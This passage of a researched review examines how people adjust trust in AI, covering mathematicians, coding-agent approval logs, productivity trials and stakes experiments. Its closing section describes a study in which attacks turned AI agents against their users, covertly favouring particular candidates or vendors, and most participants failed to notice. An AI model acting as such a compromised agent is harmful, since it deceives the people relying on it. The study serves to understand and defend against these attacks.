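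Some participants had probably missed the flaws. Estimated trust fell on three of the nine occasions when the chatbot corrected an answer, and Ding and colleagues suggest that the correction had revealed a problem the user had not seen. If so, before the correction these participants had not noticed anything that would lead them to revise their trust.

The numbers are far too small to show that experts and non-experts react equally. The estimate is also rough, and the researchers have not validated it. About 85% of it depends on whether the user accepted an answer and the rest on their ratings, so someone who spotted a flaw but accepted the answer anyway might hardly affect it. A flaw also did not always mean that the system had become lastingly worse, so leaving trust unchanged was sometimes reasonable.

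### Mathematicians and a jump in ability

Outside the laboratory, many mathematicians met a large improvement in AI at once. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), few mathematicians had expected this so soon, and some who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began to try them. The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* describes later research results, in which an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 and a Google DeepMind system solved nine open Erdős problems.

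The change soon showed in new mathematics papers. The share acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

Mathematicians were confident and had firm views, yet many changed what they did within months. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the argument that expertise slows revision, in which experts keep their view whatever the AI does. The nature of their work probably helped, because a proof is right or wrong regardless of who wrote it, and a computer can check every step once someone has translated it into a formal language. A mathematician who doubts an AI's proof can therefore find out that the doubt was mistaken, whereas a doctor who grades an AI against their own answers never does.

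Even so, checking an AI's argument is often hard. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics signed by hundreds of mathematicians, warns that AI produces plausible but unreliable arguments that are difficult to tell from correct proofs. Most users don't have a formal version of every argument. If mathematicians rely on AI more without checking its arguments, they may have gone from revising their trust too little to revising it too much.

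Disclosures can't settle whether expertise speeds or slows revision, because they measure reliance imperfectly. Authors disclose very different uses of AI. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) reports using a model to find examples and legal precedents, recall words and help with the bibliography, while doing all the writing unaided. Another author might disclose that AI found the central proof. In August, 6% of papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution, which was about a quarter of the papers that acknowledged any use. Authors also seldom disclose whether they checked the output line by line or accepted it as it came, which is what matters for reliance.

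Disclosure habits have also been changing. The Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, and Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure. In September, for *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) checked a week of new papers in two fields to see what their authors disclosed, partly to contact some of them about their responsibility to report their methods. Efforts like these could raise the number of disclosures even if AI use did not increase, while authors who use AI without disclosing it lower that number.

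The share of papers that disclose AI use can also rise without any mathematicians changing their minds. Suppose 100 mathematicians write one paper each, and 20 of them use AI and disclose it. If AI then lets those 20 write three papers each, the share of papers with a disclosure rises from 20% to 43%.

The growth from 4% to 25% in four months is probably too large for these effects to explain fully. It shows that experts can revise quickly, but without a matching count for people outside mathematics, it does not show whether they revised faster than non-experts would have.

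### Knowing about AI instead of the task

Knowledge of AI gives users different information than domain expertise does. Someone who understands AI may not be able to judge whether an answer is right, as a domain expert can, but has a better idea of when answers are likely to be wrong.

AI systems often do worse on cases unlike those they learned from. Suppose an AI is 95% accurate on familiar cases and 60% accurate on unfamiliar ones. If 20% of a clinic's cases are unfamiliar, the AI's overall accuracy there is 88%. If the clinic then starts to serve a different population and half of its cases become unfamiliar, accuracy falls to 77.5%. A lay user who has learned to expect this can become more careful as soon as the patients change, before seeing any errors, while a domain expert who doesn't expect it has to discover the decline from the errors.

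That lay user still can't tell which of the unfamiliar answers are wrong. Rejecting them all would also discard the 60% that are right, so the knowledge is most valuable to someone who can check the answers or pass them to an expert. The user also has to recognise what is unfamiliar to the AI, which may look ordinary to a person.

The Danish survey offers indirect evidence on how such knowledge affects reliance. More than 80% of the physicians said they knew about generative AI, so general awareness did not prevent the discount. More specific understanding may matter, since physicians who acknowledged that the tool used more data than they had, or who pointed to its statistical properties, were more likely to use its results. Physicians who were sceptical of the tool or worried about its lack of transparency were less likely to use them. But Huang and colleagues asked about these views after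 the first six cases, so some physicians may have been explaining a choice they had already made.

Those answers concern how much physicians used a tool whose accuracy never changed, so they can't show whether knowing about AI helps people revise their trust. A direct test would teach some lay users where an AI is likely to fail, change the mix of cases without telling them, and compare their reliance on the AI with that of untrained users and domain experts. If such knowledge helps, the trained users would become cautious earlier than the domain experts, but would reject more right answers along with the wrong ones.

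## Experienced users of coding agents

Usage records can show whether users act on their revised estimates of an AI. The most detailed records come from coding agents, programs that take an instruction in ordinary language and then read files, write code and run commands until they finish or need help. A user can approve each action beforehand, watch the agent work, or let it work unattended.

Tool experience and programming skill don't always go together here. A programmer with 20 years behind them may have installed the agent yesterday.

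### From approving each step to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed records of the company's own agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between an instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

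Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. A new user who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, because they can reject an action before the agent takes it. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. On this reading, people learn that most actions are fine and stop checking each one.

A higher interruption rate is some evidence that people are watching the agent, but it doesn't measure how many errors they catch, because they also interrupt for other reasons. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had what they needed.

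The shift to automatic approval also probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. If the interruption rate for each type of approval stayed fixed, it would have to be 1% for manual approval and 21% for automatic approval for the average to rise from 5% to 9% as automatic sessions went from 20% to 40%. Automatic turns do give people more to interrupt, but a 21-fold difference seems unlikely.

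### The same curves without any learning

Both curves compare people at different levels of experience, so they could rise even if no individual user's behavior changed. The analysis covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Many new users never become that busy, and those who do may have worked differently from the start.

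Here is an imaginary population in which nobody learns anything:

| | Share of new users | Sessions with automatic approval | Turns interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users, who leave before 750 sessions | Two-thirds | 10% | 3% |
| Heavy users, who stay | One-third | 40% | 9% |
| Average among new users | | 20% | 5% |
| Average at 750 sessions | | 40% | 9% |

The averages match Anthropic's figures almost exactly. To tell this apart from learning, one would have to look at how the people who reached 750 sessions behaved in their first 50.

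A related possibility is that dissatisfied users quit, leaving the ones who were happy with the agent. This could easily explain the rise in automatic approval. It explains the interruptions less well, because satisfied users should have fewer reasons to stop the agent, unless they also give it harder work.

Harder work could explain why experienced users both approve more steps automatically and interrupt more often. Approving every step by hand becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, and Anthropic found that people interrupted more on complex tasks. If people give the agent bigger jobs as they get used to it, both behaviors may increase without any change in how often they think it is right. But giving it bigger jobs is itself a form of reliance, so their trust may still have grown somewhat.

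Some of the rise in automatic approval must also come from the default setting. Users started with manual approval, and some only later discovered a setting they would have wanted on the first day. Anthropic acknowledges this, and also that harder tasks may have raised the interruption rate. In August 2026 the company reversed the default for individual and team plans, so an automated check, rather than the user, now reviews actions. New users who never open the settings therefore hand over approval in their first session, which will make later approval rates a much weaker measure of trust.

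### Approving out of routine

People may also turn off permission prompts because they are tired of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for a whole task.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. They used the agent in a test environment without knowing what the researchers were measuring, and partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

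Anthropic was arguing for its new default, and the test favoured that argument because the testers weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. By Miller's standard for trust experiments, they had too little at stake, and people guarding their own code would probably do better. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly because testers became less attentive as the prompts piled up, and partly because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

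Even with a generous allowance for all this, the result suggests that a switch to automatic approval need not reflect higher trust, since someone who was approving almost everything unread gives up little real oversight by switching. Anthropic reports that fatigue with the approval prompts was pushing engineers at the payroll company Gusto to bypass the checks altogether.

Even with manual approval, some commands can run without the user seeing them. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. A record of a "manual" session can therefore include many actions that nobody reviewed.

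The rejected plans are more encouraging, because they suggest that people pay real attention to plans. A plan is short, comes when changing course is still easy, and concerns something the user knows about, namely what they want. Some users will have rejected a plan because they changed their minds about the task, not because the plan had errors, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how well users check plans.

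### Longer runs and new models

Anthropic found that the longest turns in which the agent worked alone, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The growth was steady across several model releases. If users had revised their reliance promptly whenever a better model came out, the length of these turns should have jumped at each release.

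This is evidence that the models' growing ability was not the only cause, but users may still have responded to it. People try a new model on different days and gain confidence at different speeds, so a sudden improvement can produce a gradual rise in the average. The published line was also a seven-day average, which smooths out any jump. The trend also covers only the longest 0.1% of turns. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so the trend describes unusual jobs more than ordinary habits.

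Turn length is also an imperfect measure of trust, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. If the new users took as many turns as the existing ones but none of the very long ones, the 99.9th percentile of the combined group would equal the 99.8th percentile of the old group. The figure would then fall even if no one had become more cautious. Anthropic suggests that such dilution played a part, along with people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

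Between August and December 2025, the coding agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff could have appropriately increased their trust as the agent improved, but interventions would also have fallen if they had stepped in at every mistake and never revised their trust, because mistakes became rarer.

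Anthropic concludes that users give the agent less freedom than it could handle. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. A user who expects the agent to fail half the time has good reason to check its work before it finishes. Whether users relied on the agent too little depends on how bad a failed run would have been for them, which the logs don't record.

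### Knowing the task and knowing how to program

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), separates skill at the task from a career in programming. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated how well the user understood the task. An accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce would count as an expert, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner.

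An expert's prompt led the agent to take about 12 actions, and a novice's about five. So people who knew more about the task handed over more work at a time, the opposite of the blanket distrust that some studies found among doctors and forecasters. But much of the gap seems to come from other differences. After Anthropic accounted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over four steps, that is about 41% more, compared with 140% in the raw figures. The adjustment did not include the user's number of previous sessions, so experience with the tool could explain some of the remaining difference.

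Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure without a line of code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Experts seem better able to correct the agent and carry on, while novices more often give up on it. These are very different ways to recalibrate trust after the same evidence. But part of the result is built into the rating, because the model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user.

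Occupation mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

Surveys suggest that experienced programmers delegate at least as much as others. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of over 15,000 professional developers by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found that about a quarter of senior developers had agents write more than 80% of their code, while a smaller share of juniors did. Seniors were only slightly above the overall figure of around 22%, and the differences between regions were far larger (about 16% in Europe against 32% to 35% in China, Japan and South Korea). Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Sarkar in which experienced developers were more likely to accept agent-written code.

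Delegation also grew quickly. JetBrains asked developers in spring 2025 and again a year later which jobs they would leave to AI, as the Japanese technology site @IT reports in @IT's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変*:

| Job developers would leave to AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 55% | 75% |
| Restructuring existing code | 38% | 60% |
| Writing the main logic of an application | 18% | 50% |
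| Reviewing code | 33% | 43% |

Between two survey rounds, developers' willingness to let AI write the main logic nearly tripled, while their willingness to let it review code rose much less. The increases should have been more alike if developers had only become more positive about AI in general. They seem to have revised their views task by task, which Lee and See call functional specificity. The answers are about what developers would do, and comparing two separate rounds doesn't show who changed their mind.

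### Experienced developers and the time AI saves

Experienced programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, which the programmer Simon Willison described on his blog. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers estimated afterwards that it had shortened their work by about 20%.

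The developers made this mistake despite knowing their code extremely well, probably because they lacked the relevant feedback. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, but does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never finds out how long the other way would have taken. Someone could therefore catch every error the AI made and still misjudge whether using it was worthwhile. The participants' experience with AI tools varied, but with only 16 people, the trial was too small to show much about whether more experience would have helped.

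Over 2025, many open-source developers took up agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and in August METR (2026) started a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Tasks now took those ten 18% *less* time with AI (plausible range 38% less to 9% more) and the 47 newcomers 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so a slowdown is still plausible for both groups.

METR thinks the real time saving was probably larger, because the developers' reliance on AI had undermined the experiment. Some people declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. One developer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from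 $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so their recorded times were unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models seem to speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

A developer who believed all along that AI saved a fifth of their time would have been badly wrong in spring 2025. Going by the estimate for the ten returning developers, the same belief would have been about right later that year, but only because the tool had changed.

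There is some evidence that developers can tell where AI helps most. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the second trial and estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. Developers made these predictions before learning whether they could use AI. A person can therefore overestimate the average benefit and still rank tasks informatively, and they need that ranking to decide which tasks to give to AI.

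### Trust by years of experience

Developers who have programmed for longer say they trust AI less. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 20% of veteran developers "highly" distrusted AI tools and 3% strongly trusted them, according to The Decoder. People who use AI more often say they trust it more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users in the same survey trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users.

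Programming experience and use of the tool are thus associated with opposite attitudes, and a study that combined them as "experience" might find no relationship. Daily use may build trust, but the relationship could also run the other way, since people who distrust a tool have little reason to use it every day.

A year later, Stack Overflow (2026) reported that the share of developers with some trust in AI's output had risen from 31% to more than 87%. Most of that increase probably comes from the answers respondents could choose from. The largest group in 2026, 48%, chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Someone who said in 2025 that they distrusted AI could choose that answer without having changed their mind. Only 6.6% said they trusted it for many tasks including important decisions at work. The respondents are also volunteers, as Our World in Data points out, and Stack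 Overflow recruits them mainly through its own site and mailing list.

The newest comparison by years of experience comes from JetBrains' 2026 survey, as reported by the Japanese outlet @IT in *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？*. In the survey, 60% of developers with one or two years' experience said that AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. Both groups could be right, because the more experienced developers' own solutions are presumably better. The gap would then reflect developers' accurate views of their own skill more than a lower opinion of AI among the experienced.

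Senior developers rate AI's work lower, yet delegate slightly more to it. The same survey found that they also work with agents differently, giving them guidelines, specifications and ways to verify the result as well as a prompt. In terms of the checking rule, they catch more errors with less effort, so they can delegate to an agent even though they rate its work lower.

Some developers who doubt AI-written code do not always check it. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports on a survey of over 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. In the survey, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to their project. Some unchecked code may have been for throwaway prototypes, where skipping the check is reasonable. Developers also appear to choose where they use AI with some care. In Stack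 Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who developed with AI used it to write code in areas they already knew, and 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems. They may prefer to use AI on familiar code because they can recognise mistakes in it, or avoid using it on live systems because mistakes there reach customers at once.

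## When mistakes become more costly

Programmers who keep AI away from live systems may do so because mistakes cause more damage there, even if they think the AI works just as well. The greater damage is often a good reason to check the AI's work more, but not a reason to conclude that the AI has got worse.

In everyday use, an AI sometimes becomes less reliable when its mistakes could do more harm, because the cases change too. When a hospital moves its chatbot from practice quizzes to real prescriptions, for example, the chatbot starts to get harder questions, about patients with several illnesses at once, and its reliability may fall. Experiments can keep the cases the same and change only the harm a mistake would do.

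### Checking more without trusting less

The clearest sign that people can judge an automated aid's reliability separately from the consequences of a mistake comes from a 2021 virtual-reality testbed, described in Hösterey's dissertation. In its first use, 65 people repaired transmitter masts on an imaginary planet. To reach each fault, they walked along a ramp that would break if they had chosen the wrong protective coating for the atmosphere. An automated aid helped diagnose the atmosphere, and participants could check its diagnosis against instrument readings. The ramp was sometimes half a metre above the ground and sometimes 70 metres.

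Participants whose aid named an exact diagnosis checked it more at 70 metres than near the ground, but they reported the same trust in it at both heights. They seem to have responded to the risk of a worse fall without deciding that the aid was less reliable. The aid never made a mistake, so the extra checking can't have been a reaction to errors, and the experiment can't show whether people at a greater height would have caught more errors.

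Higher stakes also seem to strengthen the connection between what people think of a system and what they do with it. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley (2016) had 88 people do a simulated flight task with a signalling system that was right 90% or 60% of the time and prone to either false alarms or misses. They told a high-risk group that poor performance would mean staying longer without extra pay. The false-alarm rate affected how people responded to alarms. Some aspects of trust helped to explain its effects on behavior, but only in the high-risk group. Hösterey later found that one simple trust rating helped to explain how an aid's reliability affected behavior, again only under risk. Even then, trust ratings were a limited substitute for observing what people did.

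A likely reason is that people with little to lose can follow an aid they distrust, because checking it is more trouble than a mistake. When mistakes become more serious, the same distrust gives them a reason to check. Outdated trust also becomes more dangerous, because a user who hasn't noticed that the aid has got worse may keep relying on it.

### Paying people to be right

Two experiments with nearly the same title used money to raise the stakes, and they point in different directions.

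In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked online workers to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Workers gave an answer, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. They got no feedback, and the AI was wrong on about half of the reviews. One group received fixed pay. The other could lose part of a bonus with each wrong answer, 80 cents out of $2 on half of the reviews and 10 cents out of $1 on the other half.

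In the first experiment, with 85 people, workers facing the larger losses switched to right advice more often than workers on fixed pay, but they were no better at resisting wrong advice. Haduong and Smith report that people discounted bad advice more when the stakes were higher. Their comparison is with the low-stakes reviews, on which the bonus group resisted wrong advice less well than the fixed-pay group. The bonus group may have been careless with those reviews because they could get all eight wrong and still keep 20 cents of the dollar.

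The improvement in accepting right advice was also tiny, at 0.023 on a scale where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means complete separation. Accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with bonuses, about the level of chance. In a second experiment, 76 people also saw which words had influenced the AI, and the improvement in accepting right advice was no longer statistically significant. These results are weak support for the paper's conclusion that high stakes lead people to use AI advice more appropriately. A bonus can make people try harder, but these workers had almost no way to tell right advice from wrong.

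The second experiment used a task that people could learn. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 online participants diagnosed an invented bone disease from images of creatures made of blocks. A diagnosis required at least two symptoms. Participants practised on images shown with the right answers, judged 40 more alone, and then judged the same 40 with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of them.

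The low-stakes group could earn a £1.50 bonus, which shrank if their accuracy fell below 75%, and read that the disease was mild. The other group could earn £4.50, which shrank below 90%, and read that the disease was life-threatening and the treatment invasive. Johnson had four hypotheses about what higher stakes would do:

| Hypothesis | Result with AI advice |
|---|---|
| People will be more accurate | No significant difference |
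| They will over-rely less | They over-relied more |
| They will take longer | They did |
| They will trust the AI less | Median trust was 3.38 in both groups |

As in the virtual-reality experiment, people put in more effort without reporting less trust. This time, however, the effort didn't help. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer over a case were much more likely to keep a right answer when the AI disagreed. In the high-stakes group, taking longer made essentially no difference. (The paper's abstract goes further and says that these people deferred *more* to wrong advice the longer they took, but the published estimates imply an odds ratio of about 0.99, where 1 means no relationship.)

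It is uncertain whether higher stakes increased over-reliance. Johnson's main measure also counts wrong answers that people would have given without the AI's advice. When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, the typical participant kept the right answer 42% of the time with low stakes and 33% with high stakes, a difference just short of statistical significance.

If people did defer more, deferring was a poor way to earn the bonus. Copying every recommendation would have scored 70%, which earned about £1 in the low-stakes group and nothing in the high-stakes group. Johnson suggests that people under pressure who couldn't verify their own judgment let the AI decide, perhaps to share responsibility for the decision.

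Another possible explanation is that the story made a missed disease seem worse than a false alarm. Suppose missing a disease does 100 units of harm and treating a healthy patient does 5. Treatment is then worthwhile if the chance of disease is above 5/(5 + 100), or about 5%. If the harm from a miss rises to 500, the threshold falls to about 1%. A person who reasons this way will accept more of an AI's false alarms and fewer of its false all-clears, so they could look more or less over-reliant depending on which errors the AI makes. But the bonus treated both errors equally, and the invasive treatment made false alarms worse too, so it's hard to say how much this mattered.

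It is also unclear how much higher the stakes felt to the high-stakes group. Both groups gave the importance of the diagnoses a median rating of five out of five. Either the low-stakes group was already taking the task very seriously, or the scale did not go high enough to show a difference.

### Warnings before the first ride

People can also learn about risks before they use a system. Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, tested the effect of such information with 70 people, mostly students and young adults. The researchers told one group that self-driving vehicles had 9.1 accidents per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers. They told another that human error caused 94% of serious crashes and that automation could save lives. A third group received no such information. Everyone then watched recordings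 of two real automated rides in random order, one that went smoothly and one in which the car got into trouble around a construction zone.

Before the rides, the warned group trusted automated vehicles least and the reassured group trusted them most. This was a sensible response, because crash rates are evidence about reliability, so the experiment doesn't test whether people confuse reliability with cost. After the rides, the information no longer made a significant difference to either trust or perceived risk. What people had just watched mattered far more:

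| Information beforehand | Perceived risk (smooth ride / faulty ride) | Trust (smooth ride / faulty ride) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.86 / 5.40 | 5.18 / 3.39 |
| Warning | 3.94 / 5.22 | 5.12 / 3.22 |
| Reassurance | 3.66 / 4.99 | 5.35 / 3.49 |

Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that risk information may have reduced the effect of the errors, but the differences between groups are small and could easily be chance. On a seven-point scale, perceived risk was higher for the faulty ride than for the other ride by 1.54 points in the group without information, 1.33 in the reassured group and 1.28 in the warned group. Since the gap was also smaller in the reassured group, a warning can't be the whole explanation. The gap in trust between the two rides was slightly larger in the warned group than in the others.

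It is still plausible that warning users about errors reduces the trust they lose after one, because people who already expect errors should learn less from seeing one. Suppose a reassured user expects a system to be 90% reliable and a warned user expects 70%, each as firmly as if they had seen 10 cases. After one error, their estimates should fall to about 82% and 64%, a drop of about 8 points for the reassured user and 6 for the warned one. The warned user is better calibrated only if their estimate is closer to the system's true reliability. A warned user's rating may also fall less simply because it starts nearer the bottom of the scale.

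Besides lowering expectations, a specific warning can limit how much trust a failure destroys. Someone who knows that a car struggles with roadworks can treat a failure there as a known weakness and keep trusting the car on ordinary roads. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) is a study of automated driving in which malfunctions and requests for the driver to take over temporarily reduced trust. Trust recovered as the car drove without errors, and giving drivers transparent information beforehand could prevent the fall.

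Telling drivers about a car's faults in advance is useful if their trust would otherwise have fallen too far. But if the car later got worse, drivers might dismiss new faults as the ones they had already heard about. Neither driving experiment tested this.

### Knowledge of the field and perceived risk

People who know a field well might better understand how much harm a mistake in it could do. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 online participants ask a simulated AI adviser how to invest their savings, then rate how risky it would be to follow the recommendation. People who said they knew more about finance saw slightly more risk. For each extra point of self-rated knowledge, perceived risk was about 0.11 points higher, with both measured on seven-point scales.

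This association disappears in some of the paper's models, apparently because they estimate it for someone who rates the adviser's human-likeness at zero, which is below the bottom of the scale. The association returned when the researchers refitted one of these models to estimate it for someone who gives an average rating.

People who rated their knowledge highly also tended to trust the adviser more. A person can think an adviser is competent and still see that an investment might lose money. But the study gives only weak support to the idea that knowledgeable people separate these two judgments better. Participants rated their own knowledge, and some may choose high numbers for everything. The study also never varied the stakes, and nobody had to invest anything.

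Reani and colleagues also found that people who saw the adviser as more human had more confidence in its competence, and this confidence was associated with lower perceived risk. The pattern was somewhat stronger among people who rated their knowledge low. A friendlier version of a chatbot might make novices feel safer even when the stakes hadn't changed, although the human photos, names and conversational style that the researchers tested did not significantly change trust.

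Another way to look for an effect of stakes is to compare fields. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 laypeople to imagine being a patient and watch a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. The technician made either no errors or two, which a reference book or an AI then helped to correct. The researchers combined the results with data from 157 people in an earlier study of academic advising, where mistakes usually matter less.

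In both fields, people who saw errors rated the human expert lower on all eight measures, including expertise, general trust and willingness to use the expert again. The researchers detected no difference between the fields in how much lower these ratings were. For expertise, one would expect this result from people who judge reliability separately from the consequences of errors, because the same mistake is equally good evidence about skill whether or not it could do serious harm. The result is less expected for willingness to use the expert again, because a patient has more reason than a student to avoid someone who makes mistakes.

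But every scan in this story ended successfully, so no patients were harmed. The AI also never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show how stakes affect reactions to an AI's mistakes. The two studies differed in much more than stakes, including the profession and the format (a video in one, an interactive task in the other), and failing to detect a difference in the penalties doesn't show that they were equal.

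The fields differed in how people reacted to the use of AI. In the medical study, participants rated the technician's expertise at an average of 5.7 out of 7 when an AI monitored the scan automatically, 5.0 when the technician asked an AI to check, and 4.6 when the technician used only the book. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. There was no comparable pattern in advising. Some participants took the technician's request for help as a sign of inexperience, while others thought it was conscientious. A professional who responds to higher stakes by visibly asking for more checks may therefore worry about looking less competent.

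### From a small bonus to professional risk

None of these studies raised the stakes for domain experts and novices working on the same cases, so they don't directly support the claim that experts adjust better when errors have more serious consequences. Haduong and Smith recommend comparing online workers with experts under pressure.

Professionals probably also take more care when more depends on the answer, since this effect appeared with both a virtual 70-metre drop and a £4.50 bonus. The effect may be smaller for them, because they already work with serious consequences every day and more serious ones may change their behavior little. They may also get used to the danger. In the virtual-reality experiment, participants' sense of risk faded during a single session, especially at the greater height.

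The finding that extra care didn't improve people's decisions is less likely to apply to experts. Workers who couldn't recognise a fake review gained little from thinking harder about the AI's verdict, but a radiologist who takes longer can examine the scan again, order another test or ask a colleague. Higher stakes could therefore widen the gap between experts and novices, even if both try equally hard. Under the checking rule, the two groups may also need to start checking at different stakes.

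Professional stakes also differ in kind from a laboratory bonus. A study participant who makes a mistake loses money, but when a doctor makes one, the patient suffers the harm and the doctor may face blame that depends on the kind of mistake. Such accountability made two radiologists in the aneurysm study feel obliged to follow up the software's alarms, but led the experienced workers in *Algorithm Augmented Work* to reject advice. Haduong and Smith describe a 2023 survey of business managers in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and made their reliance on AI less appropriate, though the survey relied on managers' own accounts of their behavior.

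An employer who punishes one kind of error more severely may get fewer of those errors without making staff better at judging when the AI is right. For example, if doctors are blamed mainly for missed tumours, they have good reason to follow up more of the AI's alarms, including the false ones.

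## Attacks, incidents and the gap between worry and use

Users can still draw on their knowledge of how often a system is right if its mistakes begin to do more harm, but much of that knowledge stops applying once somebody starts trying to cause mistakes.

### Why a clean record stops helping

Suppose an email assistant handles 300 messages without an error. If future messages resemble those 300, its user can be 95% confident that the assistant will get fewer than 1% of them wrong. But if none of the 300 came from someone trying to misdirect the assistant, the record is almost no evidence of how the assistant will handle the first message that does.

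An attacker who wants to go unnoticed will avoid odd-looking errors, such as a reply addressed to the wrong person, so checking becomes less useful when the danger grows.

Attacks that nobody notices distort the user's estimate because they look like successes. Suppose a newcomer sees nine right answers and one wrong one, then three that an attacker has corrupted. Under the counting rule, the newcomer's estimate should fall from 90% to 69% (9 in 13). If the newcomer mistakes all three for right answers, it rises to 92% (12 in 13).

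A user facing an adversary therefore has to judge an agent more by its circumstances than by its results. The useful questions are whether it reads material from strangers and how much damage it could do if that material misled it.

### Whether people notice a compromised agent

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this so far. Its 303 online participants, 87% of whom used language models frequently or every day, each did three tasks with an AI agent, such as choosing a job candidate or planning a trip. In every task, an attack had turned the agent against its user, for example by making it favour a particular candidate or vendor. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about security. Afterwards they asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

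Participants also saw one of three kinds of warning:

| Warning | IT professionals noticed | Others noticed | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 6.8% | 9.6% | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 18.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted suspicious output | 22.2% | 26.5% | 25.0% |

Even when an alert stopped people's work at the suspicious output, they missed three-quarters of the attacks. They understood what had happened even less often, and only 2.7% correctly identified an attack, according to the paper.

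The differences between warnings are less certain than they look. Every task included an attack, so the study couldn't measure how often people would have reported something odd when nothing was wrong. A frequent warning might simply make people say "unsure" more often. The paper also gives different group sizes in its methods (about 100 people per warning) and its results (183, 60 and 60).

The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. In a web-search task, people noticed 50% of attacks with the alert and 9.8% with the single notice. In a travel task, the figures were 15% and 7.9%. Li and colleagues point out that a search result is easy to check, unlike an itinerary. This fits the rule that easy checks are worth making more often, although only about 20 people saw the alert in each task.

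People who missed an attack often said they trusted AI agents more afterwards, particularly if they had seen one of the stronger warnings. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. Because they hadn't noticed the attack, they believed three tasks had gone well under their supervision, so it was reasonable for their trust to rise.

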